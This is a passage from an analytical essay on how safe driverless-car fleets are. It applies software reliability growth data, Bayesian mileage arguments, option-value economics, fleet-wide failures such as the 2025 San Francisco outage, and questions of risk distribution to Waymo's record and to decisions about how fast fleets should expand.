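In four of the 14 driverless recalls from April 2023 to November 2026, the failure is known to have recurred or the first patch was only partial. If each recall counts as one attempted repair, the chance that a repair works, p, is at most about 0.7, although repairs that never led to a recall may work more often. A p of 0.7 raises the bound for 500 modes from 0.68 to 0.97 failures per million miles. If an operator also recognises only 28 per cent of occurrences, as in the earlier example of near-miss monitoring, the bound rises to about 3.5.

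Repairs can also create new failure modes. If removing one mode creates r new ones on average, removing the original N modes creates rN more, removing those creates r²N, and so on. The total to find is N + rN + r²N + …, which equals N/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With 500 original modes, the total is 625 if r is 0.2 and 1,000 if r is 0.5. If r is 1 or more, the repairs never finish.

This total also understates the danger of new modes, because the fleet has driven few miles with them. If an update introduced a mode yesterday, Waymo's fleet has driven less than 600,000 miles with it, so that one mode can contribute up to 0.64 failures per million miles, almost as much as the bound for all 500 old modes together. The school-bus fault, which first appeared with Waymo's August 2025 release, led to about 0.8 citations per million miles.

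An occasional fix that introduces a new fault matters less over the long run. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that once the software has run long enough after such a fix, the new fault has had nearly as much chance to appear as the one it replaced. A company that updates its driverless vehicles every few weeks may never reach that point, because some of its faults will always be new.

### Adams's study of IBM software

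The best-known data on how fault rates vary come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. Adams estimated how often each fault in nine products would cause a problem and sorted the faults by that rate into eight classes. A fault in the lowest-rate class would cause a problem about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine, and a fault in the highest-rate class about once in 19 months. In every product, between 31 and 34 per cent of the faults were in the lowest-rate class and no more than 1.1 per cent were in the highest-rate class.

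*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the estimates. The table below combines the first product's eight classes into four pairs and adds each pair's share of failures, calculated from the rates.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or 1,600 years | 63% | 2% |
| 500 or 160 years | 28% | 10% |
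| 50 or 16 years | 7% | 22% |
| 5 or 1.6 years | 2% | 66% |

Removing the rarest 63 per cent of faults would therefore prevent only about 2 per cent of failures. The figure ranges from about 2 to 5 per cent across products. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) used Adams's data to show that developers could remove more than 60 per cent of the errors and cut the failure rate by less than 3 per cent.

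These data also suggest a power-law exponent of roughly 1.5, because each tenfold band has on average 3.2 times as many faults as the next more common one. At that value, common faults cause most of the failures. This evidence is more direct than that from the driving studies because Adams counted faults rather than situations, but it comes from office computers of the 1970s and 1980s. The estimates also have no class for faults rarer than once in 5,000 years.

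These results are for failures, not deaths, and they could be reversed if the rarer faults are more lethal. If faults in the two rarest classes were 200 times as lethal as the others, the ratio between the two groups of failure modes in the worked example, they would cause 83 per cent of the deaths. Repairing them would then be the engineers' most valuable work, even though it would hardly change the failure rate.

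Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had this data because it charged customers by machine usage. For driverless fleets, usage data is easier to find than fault data. Waymo publishes its mileage, but nobody publishes a list of its software faults sorted by cause.

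### When is a repair worth making?

Adams also found that fixes can introduce new design errors. Adams concluded that once a program had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was generally better off fixing problems after they occurred than installing every available fix in advance. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the study as evidence that repairs to some large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

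Suppose, for example, that engineers repair one of the 500 rare failure modes, one that occurs once per 10 billion miles, and the repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a mode that occurs once per million miles. On average, the repair adds one failure per billion miles, ten times as many as it removes.

The repair can still save lives. If the old mode kills someone one in ten times it occurs and the new mode one in 2,000, the repair removes one death per 100 billion miles and adds one per 2 trillion. The new mode would appear within about two days in a fleet the size of Waymo's, while the old one might not appear for decades. But if the new mode were as lethal as the old one, the repair would add ten times as many deaths per mile as it removed until engineers corrected the new mode. Adams's warning about fixes therefore applies to driverless cars, but his advice to wait doesn't transfer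 well, because a problem may already have killed someone by the time it is noticed.

Each further improvement also takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that had run for 6,380 seconds by its 40th failure and 74,364 seconds by its 130th. Testing time increased nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose only 3.7 times, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. An exponent of 1.5 predicts an improvement of about 3.4 times, so this system fits Adams's data quite well. If driverless cars improved at the same pace, cutting their failure rate to a tenth of its mid-2026 level would take 100 times as many miles, or 27 billion in total. The mid-2026 fleet would take about 130 years to drive that far, and a national fleet would take about three days.

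### How much do miles on old software count?

Growth models are less reliable when the software learns its behaviour from data, because they assume that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different situations, so retraining it to correct a fault in one situation can change its behaviour in others.

Replacing even a tenth of the failure modes can double the bound on the failure rate. Suppose retraining replaces 50 of the 500 modes with new ones and the fleet then drives for six weeks, or 24 million miles. The bound is 0.61 failures per million miles for the 450 old modes and 0.77 for the 50 new ones, so the total rises from 0.68 to 1.38.

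A strict approach is to ignore all miles driven before a fix. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure. Littlewood suggests that the conservative course is to treat safety-critical software as new after each fix. Koopman's proposal to "reset the odometer" after major updates follows the same reasoning.

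Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how little an observer can infer from failure-free operation alone. If the observer starts with no information about a system and it runs for t₀ miles without a failure, the chance that it runs another t miles without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 24 million miles without a death, a new version would have an even chance of driving another 24 million without one, but only a 21 per cent chance of driving another 91 million, the average distance per death on American roads.

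That calculation is too harsh for a small patch to a system with a long record, because engineers know something about the new version. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to include such knowledge without exaggerating it, called conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible death rates before the test. Few people could justify a complete prior, so they instead state one or two beliefs, and the method uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least reassuring answer.

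In their example, a company aims for a death rate ε of 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than the human rate of 2013. It has some confidence θ, from simulation and other checks, that it has achieved this. The company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. (This p is not the chance that a repair works.) If there are no deaths, the least reassuring prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. The number of miles required is then approximately

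n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε)

A company that starts out 90 per cent confident needs 69 million miles without a death, while one that is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. Good evidence from before the road test can therefore replace a lot of driving, but someone has to justify the 90 per cent confidence. Three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, so the goal of about one death per 10 billion miles is now plausible only if it is limited to deaths that the system causes.

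The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how many miles without a death are needed after an update. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent sure that the old version met the goal and 90 per cent sure that an update hasn't changed this. They can then be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version meets it. To get back to 95 per cent confidence that it is safer than human drivers, they need 112 million miles without a death, or 28 weeks at the mid-2026 mileage. If they are 99 per cent sure about the update, they need only 18 million miles, or four and a half weeks. How much the old version's miles count towards the new one therefore depends mostly on how well engineers can check what changed.

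*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to new versions and new environments by using partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after the change are related. One source of that knowledge could be a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods and leave it unchanged when they retrain the rest. But Zhao and colleagues note that retraining changes which failures the subsystem has to handle. Stopping can also be the wrong response, as when a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane and another driver's attempt to pass it caused a crash.

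Some safety engineers would give no credit for miles driven before a software change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Chambers (2025) writes that changing even one line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, voids any safety claim based on past trouble-free operation. Chambers gives the example of a July 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, when a single bad firewall rule disrupted websites around the world. Strigini, whose message Chambers was answering, agrees that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging system, but still finds the assumption useful for showing when a claim is too optimistic, because evidence that would be too weak even for a system that never changed is also too weak for one that does.

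Miles driven before a software update are still some evidence of how safe the cars are after it, though Chambers is right that a small change can do great harm. Waymo's cars ran many software versions over their 271 million miles and still had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. That record would be very unlikely if updates often made the cars much worse in ordinary traffic. The record is much weaker evidence about updates that add rare, lethal failure modes, since a few of those could leave the crash rate almost unchanged.

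### An earlier attempt to forecast improvement

Zhao and colleagues fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reported disengagements, from when its cars still had safety drivers. A disengagement is an occasion when the human driver takes control. The researchers checked how well each model had predicted later data and corrected its forecasts for past errors, without assuming that any one model was right.

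They concluded that the forecasts could help a company plan its tests but were not evidence of safety. As a system improves, its safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. Disengagements would then fall partly because drivers missed times when they should have intervened. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements might also focus on lowering that number instead of improving safety. The measure is now mostly of historical interest for Waymo's passenger service, since its cars have no driver to take over.

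### What developers can do before and during a release

Developers can catch some bad updates before deployment with regression tests, which run each new version through situations that the old one handled correctly and those in which it failed. These tests are good at catching the return of a known failure mode if they vary the situation enough. They are less useful for new failure modes, because engineers have to think of a test before they can run it.

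Replaying recorded driving in simulation can test a new version over more miles. If the version showed no new failure over 100 million replayed miles, the rule of three would put the rate of any particular new failure mode below about one per 33 million miles. The fleet would need 25 weeks to drive 100 million miles. This bound applies only to failure modes that the recordings can trigger and the simulator can reproduce. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have responded, so the simulator has to estimate it.

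Replaying only particular situations can make it much easier to detect a rare fault. If the school-bus fault caused one violation per 3,000 encounters, the rough estimate given earlier, then replaying about 9,000 encounters would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one violation. A few weeks of recordings might have been enough. Engineers would still have had to replay those encounters with the new release and check that the car stayed stopped.

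Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from common regressions that the tests miss, but it gives little protection against rare ones. Suppose a company gives an update to 5 per cent of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Those cars drive 200,000 miles in the first week. A regression that occurs once per 10,000 miles would appear about 20 times, and the company could withdraw the update before most cars had it. A regression that occurs once per million miles would have an 18 per cent chance of appearing that week, and one that occurs once per 100 million miles would have a 0.2 per cent chance.

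The best reason to expect faster progress than one-by-one repair allows is that retraining can remove many failure modes together, including some that have never occurred. If each retraining removed a fifth of the remaining rare modes and added 20 new ones that were equally rare and lethal, 500 modes would fall to 420 after one retraining and about 143 after ten. After those ten retrainings, deaths from rare modes would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.14 per 100 million miles, even if none of the modes had appeared on the road. Perfect one-by-one repair over 271 million miles removes only 13 modes.

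The number of failure modes would eventually stop falling at 100, when each retraining adds as many as it removes. If each retraining added 100 modes instead of 20, the number would stay at 500. Whether updates reduce deaths from rare failures therefore depends on how many modes each update removes and adds, and companies don't publish either number.

A company could estimate both by searching the old and new versions equally hard for failures. Suppose a search of the old version finds 100 kinds of failure, and the new version handles 30 of them correctly. An equally thorough search of the new version might find ten kinds that the old one handled correctly. The update would have removed more kinds of failure than it added, at least among those the simulator can produce. If the engineers searched only the old version, they would see the 30 improvements and none of the ten regressions, so almost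 any update would look like an improvement.

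## How much does it matter that deaths cannot be undone?

Deaths caused by software failures are no more permanent than those human drivers cause while a safer driverless fleet is delayed, so permanence can't settle how fast the fleet should grow. Slower growth saves lives mainly when engineers can use the extra time to find a lethal failure before it happens on the road. Slower growth is most likely to be worthwhile for failures that would affect many cars at once.

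### The argument for slow growth

The argument for special caution has four steps:

1. A company repairs a rare failure only after it has happened, and by then it may have killed somebody.
2. The repair protects people later but does nothing for those who have died.
3. Nobody knows how many failure modes are still hidden, or how lethal they are.
4. A fleet should therefore grow no faster than its operator can find failures.

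The first step is too strong, because near misses and simulations reveal some failures before anyone dies. The third is harder to dispute. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three alone. Fleet size doesn't change the expected number of deaths before people recognise a failure mode, so a slower-growing fleet could have the same number of deaths, spread over more years. Slow growth reduces the total if fewer cars are on the road while engineers fix a known failure, or if engineers use the extra time to find or replace the faulty software before it kills anyone.

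### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar problem in land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop land when nobody can restore it afterwards and the value of preserving it is uncertain. They found that a planner who expects to learn more has a stronger reason to wait than one who doesn't. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

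*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses a two-period model of irreversible land development. Developing now brings a benefit B in the first period and, in the second, either a gain G or, with probability h, a loss L. The expected value of developing now is therefore B + (1 − h)G − hL. A planner who waits learns which outcome will occur and develops only if it is the gain, so waiting is worth (1 − h)G. Developing now is better whenever B is greater than hL. Irreversibility makes acting now harder to justify, but a large enough immediate benefit can still justify it.

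The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. A fleet can grow gradually, and economists later disagreed about whether the result holds for such choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) concludes that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

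The theory requires waiting to yield information, since, as the OECD notes, there is nothing to gain from a delay that can't resolve the uncertainty. The case for some development becomes stronger when only development can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

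Developers of driverless cars learn both from road miles, which are like the exploratory wells, and from simulation, which is like the biologists' research. A small fleet is enough to find the common failure modes, but delaying a larger deployment helps with the rarest ones only if simulation or some other test can produce them.

The theory also uses "irreversible" in a narrower sense than the argument about deaths does. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986), an irreversible policy is one that could never be worth reversing later. A policy can be reversible in this sense even if a lake's trout go extinct. Similarly, a death is permanent, but a company can still stop its cars the next day, as Cruise stopped its driverless fleet in 2023. Counting the death as a life lost already takes its permanence into account. Option value is an additional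 consideration when the expansion itself is hard to undo, for example because people have sold their own cars or a city has closed its bus routes.

### Delay also costs lives

About 100 people died on American roads each day in 2025. If driverless cars would have prevented some of those deaths, delaying them also does irreversible harm. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where it may be impossible to recover money spent on cutting emissions or to reverse the warming that happens during a delay.

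The best-known estimate of how delaying driverless cars would affect deaths is Kalra and Groves's RAND report *The Enemy of Good* (2017). It compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Its model calculates yearly deaths with and without the cars. Users choose how safe the cars are at first and later, how fast people adopt them, how far older ones can be upgraded, and how much people drive.

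Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

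In the short term, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, it saved more lives in every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored.

The long-term result largely follows from the inputs. If the cars are always safer than human drivers, and early sales never make them less safe than they would otherwise have been, selling them sooner will usually save lives. Exceptions would require a large increase in driving or many early cars that nobody can upgrade. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, five years before the late policy allows any sales, so most of the difference in lives saved must come from the early policy putting cars on the road sooner.

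The report also assumes that the cars improve faster when they drive more miles, and it treats rapid improvement without wide deployment as implausible. The model can't test this assumption because the user has to supply the rate of improvement, as *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), its documentation, explains. Waymo's record is some evidence against the assumption, because its cars already have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers even though they aren't widely deployed. Wide deployment may still be necessary to find the rarest failures.

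The model represents safety as a death rate, so it accounts for a failure that kills many people at once only if the user includes those deaths in the rate. The model also omits public reaction. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life in the long run, so the best threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise never resumed its driverless service after one pedestrian was injured. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the report.

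Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that nobody can measure a small reduction in deaths early in a deployment. A rule that allows the sale of vehicles 10 per cent safer than human drivers would therefore rest on a prediction. The objection is sound for deaths, which are still too few to compare, but it is weaker for serious injuries, where Waymo's advantage is far larger than 10 per cent.

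### A fleet that saves 900 lives a year

Suppose a fleet drives 100 billion miles a year, about 3 per cent of all American driving. Its cars are involved in 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, while human drivers would be involved in 1.2 over the same distance, slightly more than the 2025 average. The fleet then has 300 deaths a year instead of 1,200, which saves 900 lives.

Suppose engineers suspect that the software contains a hidden failure that would kill 1,000 people before they could repair it. If they postpone the service for a year, they are certain to find the failure if it exists. Waiting leads to 900 deaths and prevents 1,000 if the failure exists, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the failure exists is above 90 per cent. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, B is 900 and L is 1,000.

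The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Delay and assumption | Expected lives lost by waiting | Chance of finding the failure | Waiting is worthwhile if the failure's probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| One year, weaker testing | 900 | 50% | Never |
| One year, with a quarter of the miles being extra trips | 600 | 100% | 60% |
| One year, with an uncertain safety advantage | 420 | 100% | 42% |
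| One month | 75 | 100% | 7.5% |
| One month, weaker testing | 75 | 50% | 15% |
| One month, with an uncertain safety advantage | 35 | 100% | 3.5% |

In the second row, waiting prevents at most 500 expected deaths, so it can't make up for the 900 lives lost. The third row includes trips that people would not have made without the fleet. People can die on these trips, but the trips don't replace any human driving.

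A short delay for a good test can be justified even if the failure is unlikely. The one-month rows give the strongest case for slow growth, but they apply only if engineers know what to test. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses might reveal a fault in how the vehicle responds to them within a month, but nobody can promise to find an unknown failure by a given date.

In the rows with an uncertain advantage, there is a 60 per cent chance that the fleet's death rate is 0.3 per 100 million miles and a 40 per cent chance that it is 1.5, which is higher than the human rate. The fleet would save 900 lives a year at the lower rate and cause 300 extra deaths a year at the higher one, so the expected saving is 420 lives a year.

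A fairly small fleet could show which rate is right. Over 1 billion miles, there would be about three deaths at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. If the operator treated eight or more deaths as a sign of the higher rate, it would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, whichever rate was right. Waymo reportedly aims to have 20,000 cars, which could drive 1 billion miles in about a year at today's mileage per car.

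Whether to run such a trial before expanding depends on how easily the operator could shrink the fleet again. If the operator couldn't shrink it, expanding at once would save an expected 420 lives every year. A year's trial would save very few lives in that year, but the operator would then expand only if the rate was low, which would save an expected 540 lives in each later year. Counting the trial year, running the trial first would have saved more lives in total after four and a half years.

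If the operator could withdraw the cars after a month, it would do better to expand at once. In that month the full fleet would have about 25 deaths at the lower rate and 125 at the higher, enough of a difference to tell the rates apart. If the higher rate was right, about 25 more people would die than with human driving. If the lower rate was right, holding a year's trial first would lead to nearly 900 more deaths than expanding at once. So an expansion that is hard to reverse needs much better evidence beforehand than one the operator can quickly undo.

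The number of deaths a delay would fail to prevent also depends on how large the fleet would have been. At the same death rates, Waymo's mid-2026 fleet would save about two lives a year. A year's pause would therefore mean few additional deaths at first, but if it postponed every later stage of growth by a year, the total would eventually equal the number of lives the full fleet would save in a year.

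Few failures could kill 1,000 people before a repair. If a failure mode has a lethality (q) of 0.1 and takes six weeks to repair, the fleet in the example would drive about 11.5 billion miles before the repair is finished. To kill 1,000 people over that distance, the mode would have to occur once per 1.15 million miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's would normally encounter a failure that common within about two days, long before anyone built the larger fleet. A mode with the same lethality that occurs once per 100 million miles would kill about 12 people during the repair. A toll of 1,000 is therefore plausible mainly if a new update introduces the failure or if one event triggers it in many cars together.

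### When many cars fail together

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. The cars in a driverless fleet share the same software and often the same remote assistants, so one cause can affect all of them. In 2024, Koopman and Widen warned that a faulty update, an overloaded mobile network or a large power cut that disabled traffic lights could affect a whole fleet.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes before the company suspended service. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one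 at the substation.

Most of the cars' individual decisions were reasonable. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply, according to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The assistants fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of disabled lights.

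Such a backlog can form when many requests arrive at once. Suppose 1,500 cars each send one request and each answer takes 30 seconds, for a total of 750 minutes of work. If the requests are spread evenly over ten hours, two assistants can handle them. If they all arrive within ten minutes, answering them in that time takes 75 assistants. At a hearing held by San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

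The stalled cars also made it harder to clear the streets. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the assistants handle each car separately.

Similar events have happened since. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A better system for handling confirmation requests would not have kept those cars from running out of charge, so fixing one cause of mass stalling can leave others in place.

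None of these accounts reports a death from the stalled cars. A stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that keeps driving when it should stop, but this is less true during a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block the streets after an earthquake, flood or fire. If they delayed an ambulance and the patient in it died, the death would not count towards the fatality share, which covers only deaths in crashes involving the vehicles.

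Simultaneous failures also make a good safety record less informative. Suppose a fleet has a one in ten chance each year of a failure that kills 100 people. The average is ten deaths a year, yet there is a 35 per cent chance that ten years will pass without any. If the same ten deaths a year happened in separate crashes, the first would probably occur within weeks. The rule of three and other calculations based on mileage assume failures are independent, so they can't rule out a rare event of this kind.

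For such events, the argument for slow growth is much stronger than for isolated failures. Doubling a city's fleet does not make an earthquake happen sooner, so the operator learns no faster, but twice as many cars may block the streets when one happens. The operator can also learn without waiting for a disaster, by sending thousands of simulated requests to its assistants at once, or by cutting the remote connection to cars on a closed track and checking whether they pull over. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after the power cut, regulators should require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. They could require this proof before a company adds cars in a city, which would delay growth only until the company passed the test.

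After the power cut, Waymo told the supervisors that it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. If the software changes work, they protect the whole fleet, whereas no comparable fix exists for a mistake that millions of human drivers make.

### Who bears the risk?

The calculations so far treat every death alike, whoever dies and however the car was driving. Koopman and Widen argue that this is too simple, partly because a technology can reduce total deaths while moving risk onto different people. They cite Noah Goodall's example, in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, the same as in the worked case, but the pedestrians may get none of the benefit.

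In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman offers a more extreme thought experiment, in which driverless cars replace all human drivers and yearly road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example to argue that people could reasonably reject a system that saves 30,000 lives a year.

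Some official guidance takes a similar position. Koopman and Widen report that in 2017 a German ethics commission required driverless cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers. A 2020 European Commission report went further and recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if the total falls.

One reply is that a ban on shifting risk from one group to another can also kill people. In Goodall's example, rejecting the cars would save 100 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 1,000 car occupants. Those occupants have as strong a claim to their lives as the pedestrians, even though nobody can identify the people in either group in advance. Human driving already distributes risk unfairly. In 2022 it killed 7,522 American pedestrians, many of whom did not benefit from the trip that killed them.

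The rule also depends on how finely people divide road users into groups. If a regulator compared 100 groups and the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers for each, about five would, by chance, appear to face a significantly higher risk at the usual 5 per cent level. The rule works better for a few broad groups chosen beforehand, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. If one of them faces more risk, the operator may be able to correct this, for example by making the cars drive more slowly near schools, without giving up most of the lives saved elsewhere.

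Koopman and Widen object to exposing road users to extra danger now so that the lessons make cars safer later. This objection applies clearly to an unsafe test car, such as the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg. It is weaker against a fleet that is already safer than human drivers for the people around it, because those people don't bear extra risk for the benefit of future road users.

Another objection is that a low average death rate would not excuse a company whose driverless car negligently killed somebody, for example by running a red light. The law judges a human driver by what happened in the particular case. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives doesn't earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". They propose holding the computer driver to the same standard as a human and making the manufacturer responsible.

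A company can accept that responsibility and still keep its fleet on the road. Courts can order it to compensate a victim's family without deciding whether the cars save lives overall. It is harder to decide what the equivalent of taking away a negligent driver's licence should be for a fleet. If a person drives 14,000 miles a year, the fleet in the worked case drives as much as about 7 million people. Someone who negligently killed ten people in a year should not drive again, but ten such deaths among 7 million drivers could be an excellent record.

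On the other hand, a software mistake can recur in every car that meets the same situation, whereas one person's mistake at a red light is weak evidence about other drivers. The risk of recurrence is a good reason to suspend the affected part of a service after even one serious failure. California did something similar when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways but let it continue on other roads.

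Koopman proposes minimum standards for a fleet, and good performance on one can't make up for failing another. They include being no more dangerous overall than human drivers, avoiding a substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and not driving in ways for which a human could lose their licence. Once a fleet meets all the standards, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

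These standards would prevent a company from using a good average to excuse a fault it could easily fix. But if failing any one of them kept a whole fleet off the road, the rule could cause many deaths over a minor breach. Limiting the service only where the fault occurs would avoid most of those deaths. It would also treat known failures differently from hidden ones, which is reasonable because the operator of a car with a known fault can choose whether to keep exposing people to it.
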